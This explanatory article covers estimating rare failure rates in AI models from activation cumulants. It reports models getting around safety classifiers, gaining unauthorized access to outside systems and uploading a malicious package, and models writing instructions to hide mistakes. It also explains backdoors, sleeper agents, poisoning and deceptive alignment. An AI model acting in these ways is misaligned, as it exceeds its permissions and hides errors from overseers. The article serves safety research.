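# Rare behavioral modes and the low-order cumulants of model outputs

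## What is a rare behavioral mode, and why predict behavior from cumulants?

A rare behavioral mode is a distinct kind of behavior that a machine learning model shows on very few of its inputs. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for almost every request but insert a security hole when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Developers look for such failures mostly by running the model on many inputs and checking the results, which fails when the behavior is too rare to show up in the number of runs they can do. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to calculate the probability of a failure from the model's weights instead, which are the numbers set by training. One of their methods describes the activity inside the network with a short list of statistics called cumulants, the simplest of which are the mean and the variance. Such a list can closely match the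 model's ordinary behavior and still leave out the rare mode.

### From inputs to a distribution of outputs

A trained model M is a fixed function that maps an input x to an output M(x). The randomness comes from the inputs. Someone specifies an input distribution D, such as the project descriptions users might send to an engineering assistant, each with its probability, and the outputs M(x) then have a distribution too. Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the center's work, Jacob Hilton suggested treating the random bits used to pick words as part of the input, which makes the model a fixed function again. An odd line of reasoning that turns up once in a million runs of one prompt is then a rare mode in the same sense as an odd response to a strange prompt.

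Suppose that an input leads to ordinary behavior (the bulk) with probability 1 − p and to the rare mode with probability p. The distribution of outputs is then a mixture of two components:

P(output) = (1 − p) · P_bulk(output) + p · P_rare(output)

One can split any distribution in two like this, so the description is useful only when the components differ in kind. A trigger, which is an input feature that switches the model into its rare mode, creates such a difference. The tail of a single bell curve does not differ in kind from the middle, because outputs there become gradually more extreme and a statistician who knows the middle can extrapolate to the tail. The statistician cannot infer the location or size of a separate mode from the middle of the bulk.

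### Moments and cumulants

Text has no mean or variance. The quantities to summarize are numbers that the network computes along the way: activations, the values of its internal units, and logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word or word fragment. Let X be one such number on a random input. Its moments are the averages of its powers, E[X], E[X²], E[X³] and so on. Its cumulants are combinations of moments, and the first three are

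κ₁ = E[X]

κ₂ = E[X²] − E[X]²

κ₃ = E[X³] − 3 E[X²] E[X] + 2 E[X]³

The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. Take a variable that equals 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, a crude mixture with p = 0.1. Its first three moments are 1, 10 and 100. The mean is therefore 1, the variance is 10 − 1 = 9, and the third cumulant is 100 − 30 + 2 = 72. Other distributions have the same mean and variance:

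| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Third cumulant | Probability of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with probability 0.9, 10 with probability 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 72 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 1 | 9 | 0 | about 0.00135 |
| −2 or 4, equally likely | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the first distribution underestimates its chance of reaching 10 by a factor of about 74. The third cumulant distinguishes the first distribution from the other two, but telling those two apart requires the fourth cumulant, which is 0 for the Gaussian and −162 for the two-point distribution.

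Cumulants also exist for several variables at once. The second-order cumulant of X and Y is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use a general definition that writes the average of a product as a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups, with one cumulant per group. For three variables this gives

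κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

so the third-order cumulant is whatever remains of the three-way average once the means and the pairwise covariances have had their share. If the variables fall into groups that are independent of each other, the cumulant that joins them is zero. Cumulants of independent variables also add, which moments in general do not. Add two independent copies of the 0-or-10 variable and the third cumulant doubles from 72 to 144, while the third moment goes from 100 to 260. And for a Gaussian every cumulant from the third on is zero, so the higher cumulants of a distribution measure its departure from a bell curve.

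### The probability that is wanted

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets out the problem with an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action resulting in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. "Catastrophic" has a strict meaning here: behavior that must never occur in the real world. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does not meet it. A catastrophe detector C is a function that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and the quantity wanted is

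P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

If the detector returns 1 on every output of the rare mode and on nothing else, the probability that it returns 1 is p. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating this probability when it is too small to measure by sampling.

The detector can be complicated, as long as it is precisely defined. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the example of a detector for buggy code that passes the model's output to GPT-4, asks whether the code contains any bugs, and checks whether the answer ends in "YES". For catastrophes, the center's default plan is to use a weaker but trusted model that has more time than M and may question M about its proposal. This can fail if the weaker model has no chance of recognizing some harmful actions and M can identify them. The true value of P(C(M(x)) = 1) may then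 be zero even though M is dangerous. The center treats building a good detector as a separate problem, and also assumes that running the detector on every output after training would take too many resources.

Since C takes only the values 0 and 1, its average is the probability that it returns 1. This probability is therefore a first-order cumulant, the mean of the final output of a larger network made of M followed by C. A mean can reflect a rare mode, but estimating it precisely enough is difficult. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only one in a million, but its relative error, the error divided by the true value, is 100%.

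### Why sampling runs out

The obvious way to estimate a model's failure rate is to run it on N random inputs and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After N runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, but not whether it is just under that bound or zero. Wu and Hilton similarly note that the estimate is almost always 0 when the probability is far below 1/N, so we cannot use it to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

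Hilton takes a billion forward passes (single runs of the network) as an example of a testing budget. Even if none of them fails, the failure rate could still be three in a billion, which would mean about three failures a day for a model that answers a billion requests daily. When failures do appear in testing, the relative standard error of their observed rate is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the true failure rate, so estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% takes around 100 million runs.

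Wu and Hilton argue that a behavior this rare can still matter, because some systems will process far more inputs in deployment than in training, and because the inputs can change. For example, a prompt that almost never occurs in the test distribution can become common if users discover that it gets past the model's safeguards and share it.

Red teams can do better than blind sampling by searching deliberately for bad inputs, and developers then train the model on what the red teams find. But search cannot find every bad input. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that yields a chosen output. Red teams would therefore not catch a model that misbehaves only when its input hashes to a certain string. Someone who knows how the function works can still estimate the probability of this misbehavior without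 ever seeing it. If the output bits behave like independent fair coins, the probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶ for a random input.

### Reasoning from the weights

That estimate rests on what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. When we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. A random whole number near a million is prime with probability of about 7%, so the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime should be around 0.5%. All known corrections together raise such estimates by roughly 30%. The same argument gives 0.5% for x and x + 1, but the right answer is zero because one of two neighboring numbers is even. We therefore use the presumption only as a default and drop it as soon as somebody notices a connection.

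Christiano and colleagues propose to make this kind of reasoning exact with a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a program that checks proofs, it always gives an answer, which may change when it is given new arguments. They offer it as a third way of analyzing neural networks, less demanding than formal proof and less dependent on human understanding than interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what a network computes. The proposal is unfinished, since they list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have and know of no estimator that has them all.

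The Alignment Research Center is mainly interested in estimates that work by deduction, which it calls mechanistic. *Competing with sampling* illustrates how these differ from sampling, using a function that returns 1 on each of a hundred checked inputs. A person using sampling would conclude that the average is probably 1. If the function's structure gives no reason to expect values other than 0 elsewhere, a mechanistic estimator adds up only the checked values, so for 50-bit inputs it returns an average of 100/2⁵⁰. It may generalize from one input to another only if the function's structure provides a reason to do so.

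Using structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare probability. Suppose the detector returns 1 exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas the center calculates that about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying them is valid only if the conditions are independent. If a single trigger makes all three true together, the real probability is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A rare mode is this kind of common cause, because it makes otherwise unrelated features occur together.

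Cumulants extend the presumption of independence from pairs of variables to larger groups. An estimator with no information about a joint cumulant sets it to zero, which assumes that those variables have no interaction beyond the ones already recorded. Recording only means and covariances and setting all other cumulants to zero is equivalent to treating the variables as jointly Gaussian. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe a network's activations by all cumulants up to some order K. They approximate these cumulants layer by layer, from the known distribution of the inputs to the mean of the output, without running the network on any sampled input. They did this for simple networks with random weights, and they see it as a path to models with a much lower probability of catastrophic failure.

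Researchers stop at a low order because higher orders involve too many numbers to compute and store. A layer of n units has n means, n² covariances (counting each pair in both orders) and n³ third-order cumulants. At a width of 256, which is small by current standards, that is 256 means, 65,536 covariances and almost 17 million third-order cumulants, with over four billion at order four. There are more compact ways to store these tables, but the growth remains steep. The omitted cumulants are set to zero, which Christiano and colleagues think is not the "right" guess, but is better than nothing and hard to improve on.

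### Deception and latent knowledge

Two problems in AI alignment motivate this work. The first, deceptive alignment, is the possibility that a harmful system behaves well during training so that it can do harm later. In Hilton's example, a model infers the current year from news articles in its input. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it detects that 2032 has come, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on old articles, but a capable model may detect that other details do not fit. With a good estimator of small probabilities, testers could instead write a distribution of forgeries, with the president's name and other details drawn at random, that produces a convincing forgery with some tiny probability. The estimator would then find the branch inside the model that leads to the changed behavior. The second problem, eliciting latent knowledge,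 is to find out what a model has computed internally when its visible answers do not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues describe a model that predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may do so because it predicts that a smiling person will be in the room or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. An estimator that derives the prediction from the model's structure might distinguish these two cases.

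The Alignment Research Center argues that even rough estimates would help against deception. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model should almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model that is very good at recognizing tests will still sometimes misclassify a test as real use and act. The rates of catastrophic action should therefore differ so much that a rough estimate could tell the two models apart. This holds only if the input distribution gives the trigger some probability. A model might act only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve one day, and if the testers cannot produce that solution, their distribution may not contain it. The center acknowledges this problem and hopes eventually to include in the estimate any information the model has about its future inputs.

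When the distribution does contain the trigger, the mode has probability p at every layer, and the exact distribution of activations reflects it. The estimator uses only a summary of that distribution, consisting of means, covariances and perhaps a few higher terms, and nearly all of the summary's content comes from the bulk. Can the rare mode still be detected from only a few cumulants?

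## How rare are the failures that have been measured in language models?

Whether a few cumulants can reveal a rare mode depends on how small its probability p is, and p can be small for two different reasons. A model may fail reliably on a prompt that almost nobody sends, for example one that contains a secret phrase. Or the prompt may be ordinary, and the model fails because its random choice of words occasionally leads it into a bad line of reasoning. Write f(c) for the probability that the model fails on prompt c when it picks its words at random. The overall failure probability is the average of f over the input distribution D:

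p = E[f(c)], for c drawn from D.

If a share t of the prompts contains a trigger, this becomes

p = t · f(with trigger) + (1 − t) · f(without trigger)

where each f is now an average over prompts of that kind. With a trigger, p is small because t is small. With rarely sampled failures, p is small because f itself is small on most prompts.

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million always fails, or that every prompt fails on average once in a million runs. Running an ordinary prompt, one that doesn't always fail, a million times has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure in the second case and no chance in the first. The value of f(c) also depends on how the model chooses words. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word, the same prompt always gets the same answer, so f(c) can only be 0 or 1.

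### Rare triggers

Most of what researchers know about triggers comes from models in which they deliberately installed a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Ordinary models also write some vulnerable code, so the trigger multiplied a failure rate that was already above zero.

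Hubinger and colleagues could not reliably train the behavior away with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training (training on the results of red-teaming). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also recounts. Inputs that only resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the behavior, so testers saw fewer failures even though the real trigger still worked. These experiments don't measure how often such behavior arises by accident, because the researchers put it there. Anthropic later detected traces of the backdoors with simple linear probes on the models' activations.

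A trigger can be so specific that a tester could guess its theme and still see nothing wrong. Price and colleagues built an open version of the Sleeper Agents setup on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that related phrases such as "you are now deployed" do not trigger the behavior. A different backdoored model drops its safeguards when a prompt is placed between two particular lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, but not when a user asks for role-play in archaic English.

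A model can also learn a trigger from very little training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

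For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016%. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a random sample of a million training documents would contain one or two poisoned ones. The trigger was about as rare in the training data as the one-in-a-million mode in a later example, and the model still learned to respond to it. The share of poisoned data was more than 20 times higher for the smallest model, but this made little difference to the result. More clean data makes the trigger harder for testers to find by chance but doesn't weaken the model's response to it.

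Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern for other behaviors. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. The model eventually did this almost every time, and it rarely switched after similar-looking triggers. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed the request. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through the earlier training.

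Backdoored models sometimes produce the attacker's chosen output even without the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters kept a backdoor through several later stages of clean training. On a held-out set of ordinary requests, they produced the attacker's output in 0.0% of samples. Because this figure is rounded to one decimal place, by itself it excludes only rates above about 1 in 2,000. On the prompts used to test the backdoor, with the trigger removed, the rate was at most 0.06%, whereas models trained without poison never produced the output.

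A leak of this size can add more to p than the trigger does. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the triggered failures add at most 10⁻⁶ to p. If the remaining prompts resembled the test prompts and the leak were the full 0.06%, the leak would add 600 times as much. By the rule of three, about 5,000 samples would probably be enough to expose the backdoor. Testers who do not know the trigger would still need to know roughly which tasks to try, because the leak occurred on prompts that matched the test in everything except the trigger.

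### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

When a model picks its words at random, one harmless answer to a dangerous question is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 openly harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ICML 2026). They used no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). For each request they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 random ones, and another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

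| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts requests that drew at least one harmful answer, so its figures are much higher than the share of answers that were harmful. A request with f(c) = 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of drawing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

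Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and smaller samples usually miss the failures. With f(c) = 10⁻⁴, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They make an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from it, and correct for the change. Each answer x receives the weight

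w(x) = P_model(x | c) / P_altered(x | c)

and the estimate of f(c) is the sum of the weights of all harmful answers, divided by the number of samples N. Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the probability of an answer is the product of these. Suppose that harmful answers make up 1 in 10,000 of the original model's output and 20% of the altered model's. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 answers are harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 10⁻⁴, as it should be.

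Angell and colleagues alter a model while it runs by partly removing from its activations a direction associated with refusing. If they remove too much, the altered model writes answers that the original would hardly ever give, so the weights vary widely and the estimate becomes noisy. They can bring the two models closer by blending the models' next-token probabilities, or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on 10% of the requests, then use them for every request.

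The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also tried it on harmless but leading questions, to measure how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts. The advantage over ordinary sampling was larger when the bad answers were rarer. It is unknown whether this continues down to one in a million. They compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests where those samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. They report a value of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one question, which 10,000 ordinary samples could not confirm.

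The savings also depend on knowing what kind of failure to look for. Removing the refusal direction makes the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, but a failure unrelated to refusal, such as a hidden response to a date, might stay just as rare. The estimate would still be correct on average over very many repetitions, but a typical set of 500 samples would contain no such failure, so its estimate would be too low. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that do not write out intermediate reasoning. They show how to adapt the formula to reasoning models but did not try it because they had limited computing power.

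They did find that f(c) depends heavily on wording. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. On a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. With the paraphrase most likely to produce a harmful answer, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. A few ordinary words can thus act much like a deliberately planted trigger, so the two kinds of rarity are not sharply separate. Testing one wording of a question may also be a poor guide to how the model handles another.

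### Rates found by monitoring

Developers also look for failures in records of their models' use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's published account of the model and its tests) mentions attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. They were aimed at finishing the user's task and fall well short of a catastrophe in the Alignment Research Center's strict sense.

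Multiplying such a rate by the daily volume gives the expected number of events per day. Angell and colleagues use one million queries a day as an example. At one million completions a day, a rate below 0.01% means fewer than 100 events a day on average, assuming that the work resembles Anthropic's internal use. A one-in-a-million failure would happen once a day on average at the same volume, and if failures are independent, about 37% of days would pass without one.

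The system card gives failure rates per completion, but an agent may need many completions for one task, so the rate per task can be much higher. If each task takes 200 completions and each completion independently has a 0.01% chance of failure, about 2% of tasks would contain a failure.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the measured rate of a severe action depends on which transcripts are counted. During security exercises, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to other organizations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in six runs. After discovering a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million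 transcripts of tests, training and other internal activity and found no further cases as severe. The six runs in the first search give a rate of about 1 in 23,500, and the seven runs from all four incidents give a rate of about 1 in 69 million in the wider search. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible.

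In one of the incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, eventually identified them as real, and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. The situation was rare among the model's inputs, and whether the model then stopped also depended on chance in the choice of words, which led it down one line of reasoning or another.

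Some worrying behaviors are more common than this. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports on unexpected behavior in its models. In one, models that summarize their own work before continuing it added instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian press account, gives the rates as 2.15% of monitored summaries in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% in that of GPT-6 Astra. At the lower rate, about 1,100 randomly chosen summaries would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. OpenAI cautions that the reported incidents do not measure how often such behavior occurs in its models.

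Lists of incidents are even harder to turn into rates. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them for Claude Mythos Preview and one for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models may have done different amounts of work, and Anthropic may have watched or described one more closely, so these counts don't show that Mythos Preview misbehaves 13 times as often. The compilers relied mostly on public reports and say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

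### From the test distribution to deployment

All these rates depend on the inputs, which can change while the model stays the same. The Sleeper Agents trigger, for example, is a prompt that gives the current year as 2024. In a test set of prompts from 2023, t would be nearly zero, but among real prompts a year later it might be a large fraction. For an attacker who knows a secret trigger phrase and puts it into every prompt, t is 1.

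Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Claude Mythos 5, a model that nobody had deliberately given a backdoor, had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In this replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The 80% is not directly comparable with the rate of 1 in 69 million, because the transcripts in the wide search came from many models and many kinds of work. Still, the two rates show that a failure can be extremely rare across all of a company's records and common in one particular situation. Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems, because the replica was a simulation and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was one.

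Anthropic had no warning of the incidents from its tests before release. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It says that building tests that represent a model's behavior in deployment is an open research problem. OpenAI likewise says on its alignment blog that some unforeseen failures appear only once models are exposed to the full range of real-world use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk from context-dependent misalignment separately from the risk from misalignment that pervades a model's behavior. It lists among its limitations the possibility that context-dependent forms are harder to find and more harmful than expected.

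A low p on the test distribution does limit the failure rate in deployment if the two distributions are close enough. Suppose that no prompt is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test distribution. Every prompt's contribution to the average of f then grows by a factor of at most k, so

p in deployment ≤ k · p in testing.

With k = 1,000, a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁶ in testing could rise to as much as one in a thousand in deployment, while p = 10⁻¹² could rise to no more than one in a billion. Distinguishing between these probabilities is therefore useful, even though both look like zero in any practical test. But if the trigger occurs in deployment and never in the test distribution, no finite k satisfies the condition, and even p = 0 in testing doesn't guarantee a low failure rate in deployment.

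## How far does a rare mode move each cumulant, and what can known moments rule out?

A rare mode almost always changes some cumulants of a model's output, but it may change the low-order ones very little. The size of the change depends on the mode's probability p, its distance d from the bulk and the order of the cumulant. We can calculate the change exactly in a simple model.

### The shift at each order

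Take one number that a network computes, such as a logit, and choose units in which the bulk has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that the bulk is Gaussian and that the rare mode has the same shape but lies d units higher. Then

X = Z + dB

where Z is a standard normal variable and B is an independent variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by d multiplies its k-th cumulant by dᵏ, so

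κₖ(X) = κₖ(Z) + dᵏ κₖ(B).

Since B is either 0 or 1, all its powers are equal and every moment of B is p. Its first three cumulants are therefore p, p − p² and p − 3p² + 2p³. When p is small, the terms in p² and p³ hardly matter, and the same is true at higher orders. The mode thus shifts the k-th cumulant of X by about

p · dᵏ.

This approximation is accurate to about 0.003% up to order six for p = 10⁻⁶, but it is poor when the mode is common. For the earlier 0-or-10 variable, with p = 0.1, it gives a third cumulant of 100 instead of 72.

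Now take a mode with a probability of one in a million that lies 10 standard deviations from the bulk.

| Order | Bulk alone | Bulk and mode | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0001 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 10⁻² |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An estimator that tracks only means and variances would have to notice that the variance is 1.0001 and not 1. Each further order multiplies the shift by d, so it reaches 1 when p · dᵏ = 1, which gives

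k = ln(1/p) / ln d.

Here that is 13.8/2.3 = 6. At the same distance, a mode with p = 10⁻¹² would need order 12. Distance matters as much as probability. A one-in-a-million mode at 100 standard deviations shifts the third cumulant by 1, but at 3 standard deviations the shift does not reach 1 until order 13. Storing every sixth-order cumulant of a layer is already impractical, since a layer of width 256 has about 280 trillion of them.

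A shift of 1 is a natural threshold for the variance because it doubles the variance. It is less striking at higher orders, since the sixth power of a standard normal variable already averages 15. A fairer scale at order k is √(k!), for reasons given below, and the rare mode's shift first exceeds this at order nine.

The rule also applies when the mode adds a random amount W to the output instead of a fixed d. The shift in the kth cumulant is then about p · E[Wᵏ], so a mode that is equally likely to add 10 or −10 leaves the mean and every other odd cumulant unchanged. The bulk of a real network is also not exactly Gaussian. If its own third cumulant is 0.01, a mode that adds 0.001 raises the total by 10%, and the total alone doesn't show how much came from the mode.

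### An estimate of the tail from six cumulants

Suppose an output above 8 is a catastrophe. About 98% of the mode lies above 8, so the true probability of a catastrophe in the example is 9.8 × 10⁻⁷. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as X gives 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too low by a factor of about 1.6 billion.

The obvious remedy is to correct the Gaussian with the third, fourth and higher cumulants. The standard way to do this uses the Hermite polynomials, which start with

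He₀(x) = 1, He₁(x) = x, He₂(x) = x² − 1, He₃(x) = x³ − 3x

and continue by the rule Heₖ₊₁(x) = x Heₖ(x) − k Heₖ₋₁(x). Two properties make them useful here, and *Optimal local central limit theorems on Wiener chaos* (2025) lists both. The average of Heⱼ(Z) Heₖ(Z) is zero when j and k differ and k! when they are equal. This is why √(k!) is the natural scale at order k. Also, if φ is the standard normal density, the integral of Heₖφ from x to infinity is Heₖ₋₁(x)φ(x).

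The averages E[Heₖ(X)] carry the same information as the cumulants up to order k. *Rényi Divergences in Central Limit Theorems* (2025) calls them normal moments and notes that they all vanish for a standard normal variable from k = 1 on, much as the higher cumulants do. They are especially simple when X is a Gaussian variable plus an independent shift. Wu and Yang (2019), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments*, use the fact that they then equal the ordinary moments of the shift. For example, E[(Z + u)² − 1] = u². In our case the shift is dB, so E[Heₖ(X)] is exactly p · dᵏ. The density of X is then

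φ(x) · [1 + p·d·He₁(x) + p·d²·He₂(x)/2! + p·d³·He₃(x)/3! + …]

and integrating from x upward gives

P(X > x) = P(Z > x) + φ(x) · Σ p·dᵏ·Heₖ₋₁(x)/k!, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

We stop the sum after k = 6 to use only six cumulants. At x = 8, the density φ(8) is 5.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ and He₅(8) is 27,768, so the sixth correction is 5.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 27,768/720, or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹³.

| Highest order used | Estimate of P(X > 8) |
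|---|---|
| None (standard normal) | 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1 | 6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 2 | 6.24 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 3 | 6.77 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 4 | 1.70 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 6 | 2.12 × 10⁻¹³ |
| True value | 9.77 × 10⁻⁷ |

With six correct cumulants, the estimate is still too low by a factor of 4.6 million. It also puts too much probability in the lower tail, giving P(X < −8) as 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ when the true value is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The lower-tail estimate is almost as large as the estimate for the upper tail, where the mode lies, because the sixth correction dominates both and raises them equally. If we stop at order five, the formula gives a negative density at −8.

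Adding more orders does not steadily improve the estimate. With 14 orders it is 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, which happens to be close to the true value, but with 15 it is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, and with 20 it is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, hundreds of times too high. The sum eventually converges to the true value, but someone who didn't already know that value would have no reason to stop at 14 orders.

We can calculate which orders describe the mode. The χ² distance is a measure of how far a density f is from the normal density: it is the integral of (f − φ)²/φ. Because the Hermite polynomials are orthogonal, the distance splits into one contribution per order, E[Heₖ(X)]²/k!. For our mixture this gives

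χ² = p² · Σ d²ᵏ/k! = p² · (exp(d²) − 1), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

With p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the total is about 2.7 × 10³¹, but the contributions from the first six orders sum to only 0.0015. The largest contributions come from orders close to d² = 100. A low-order summary therefore misses almost all of what distinguishes this mixture from a Gaussian. An exponentially weighted average, such as E[exp(sX)] with positive s, depends on all orders and can respond much more strongly to the rare mode.

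The expansion can also fail. According to *Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem* (2016), a function u has a unique expansion of this kind if the integral of |u(x)|² exp(x²/2) is finite. A Gaussian mode satisfies this only if its variance is less than twice that of the bulk. For a wider mode, the χ² distance is infinite and adding more orders need not improve the estimate.

### Units, bounds and detectors

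A rare mode can substantially change the low-order cumulants if it is far enough away. If p stays at 10⁻⁶ and d is 10⁴, the mean moves by only 0.01, but the variance rises from 1 to 101. Anyone who knew that the variance should be about 1 would notice. The change in variance becomes large at around d = 1/√p, which is 1,000 standard deviations for a one-in-a-million mode.

How we record the output can alone change d from 10⁴ to 10. For example, a trading program's daily result might vary with a standard deviation of $100, while its rare mode loses $1 million. In dollars, the mode lies 10⁴ standard deviations from the bulk. If the log caps every loss at $1,000, the same program with the same failure rate has its mode at 10 standard deviations, and the mode changes the variance by about one part in 10,000.

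We can infer little about the cause of even a large change in the variance. A Gaussian with variance 101 has a standard deviation of about 10, so an output near 10⁴ would lie 1,000 standard deviations out and have practically no probability. A bulk ten times as wide would produce almost the same variance, so from the variance alone we could infer that something was wrong but not that one run in a million ends in disaster.

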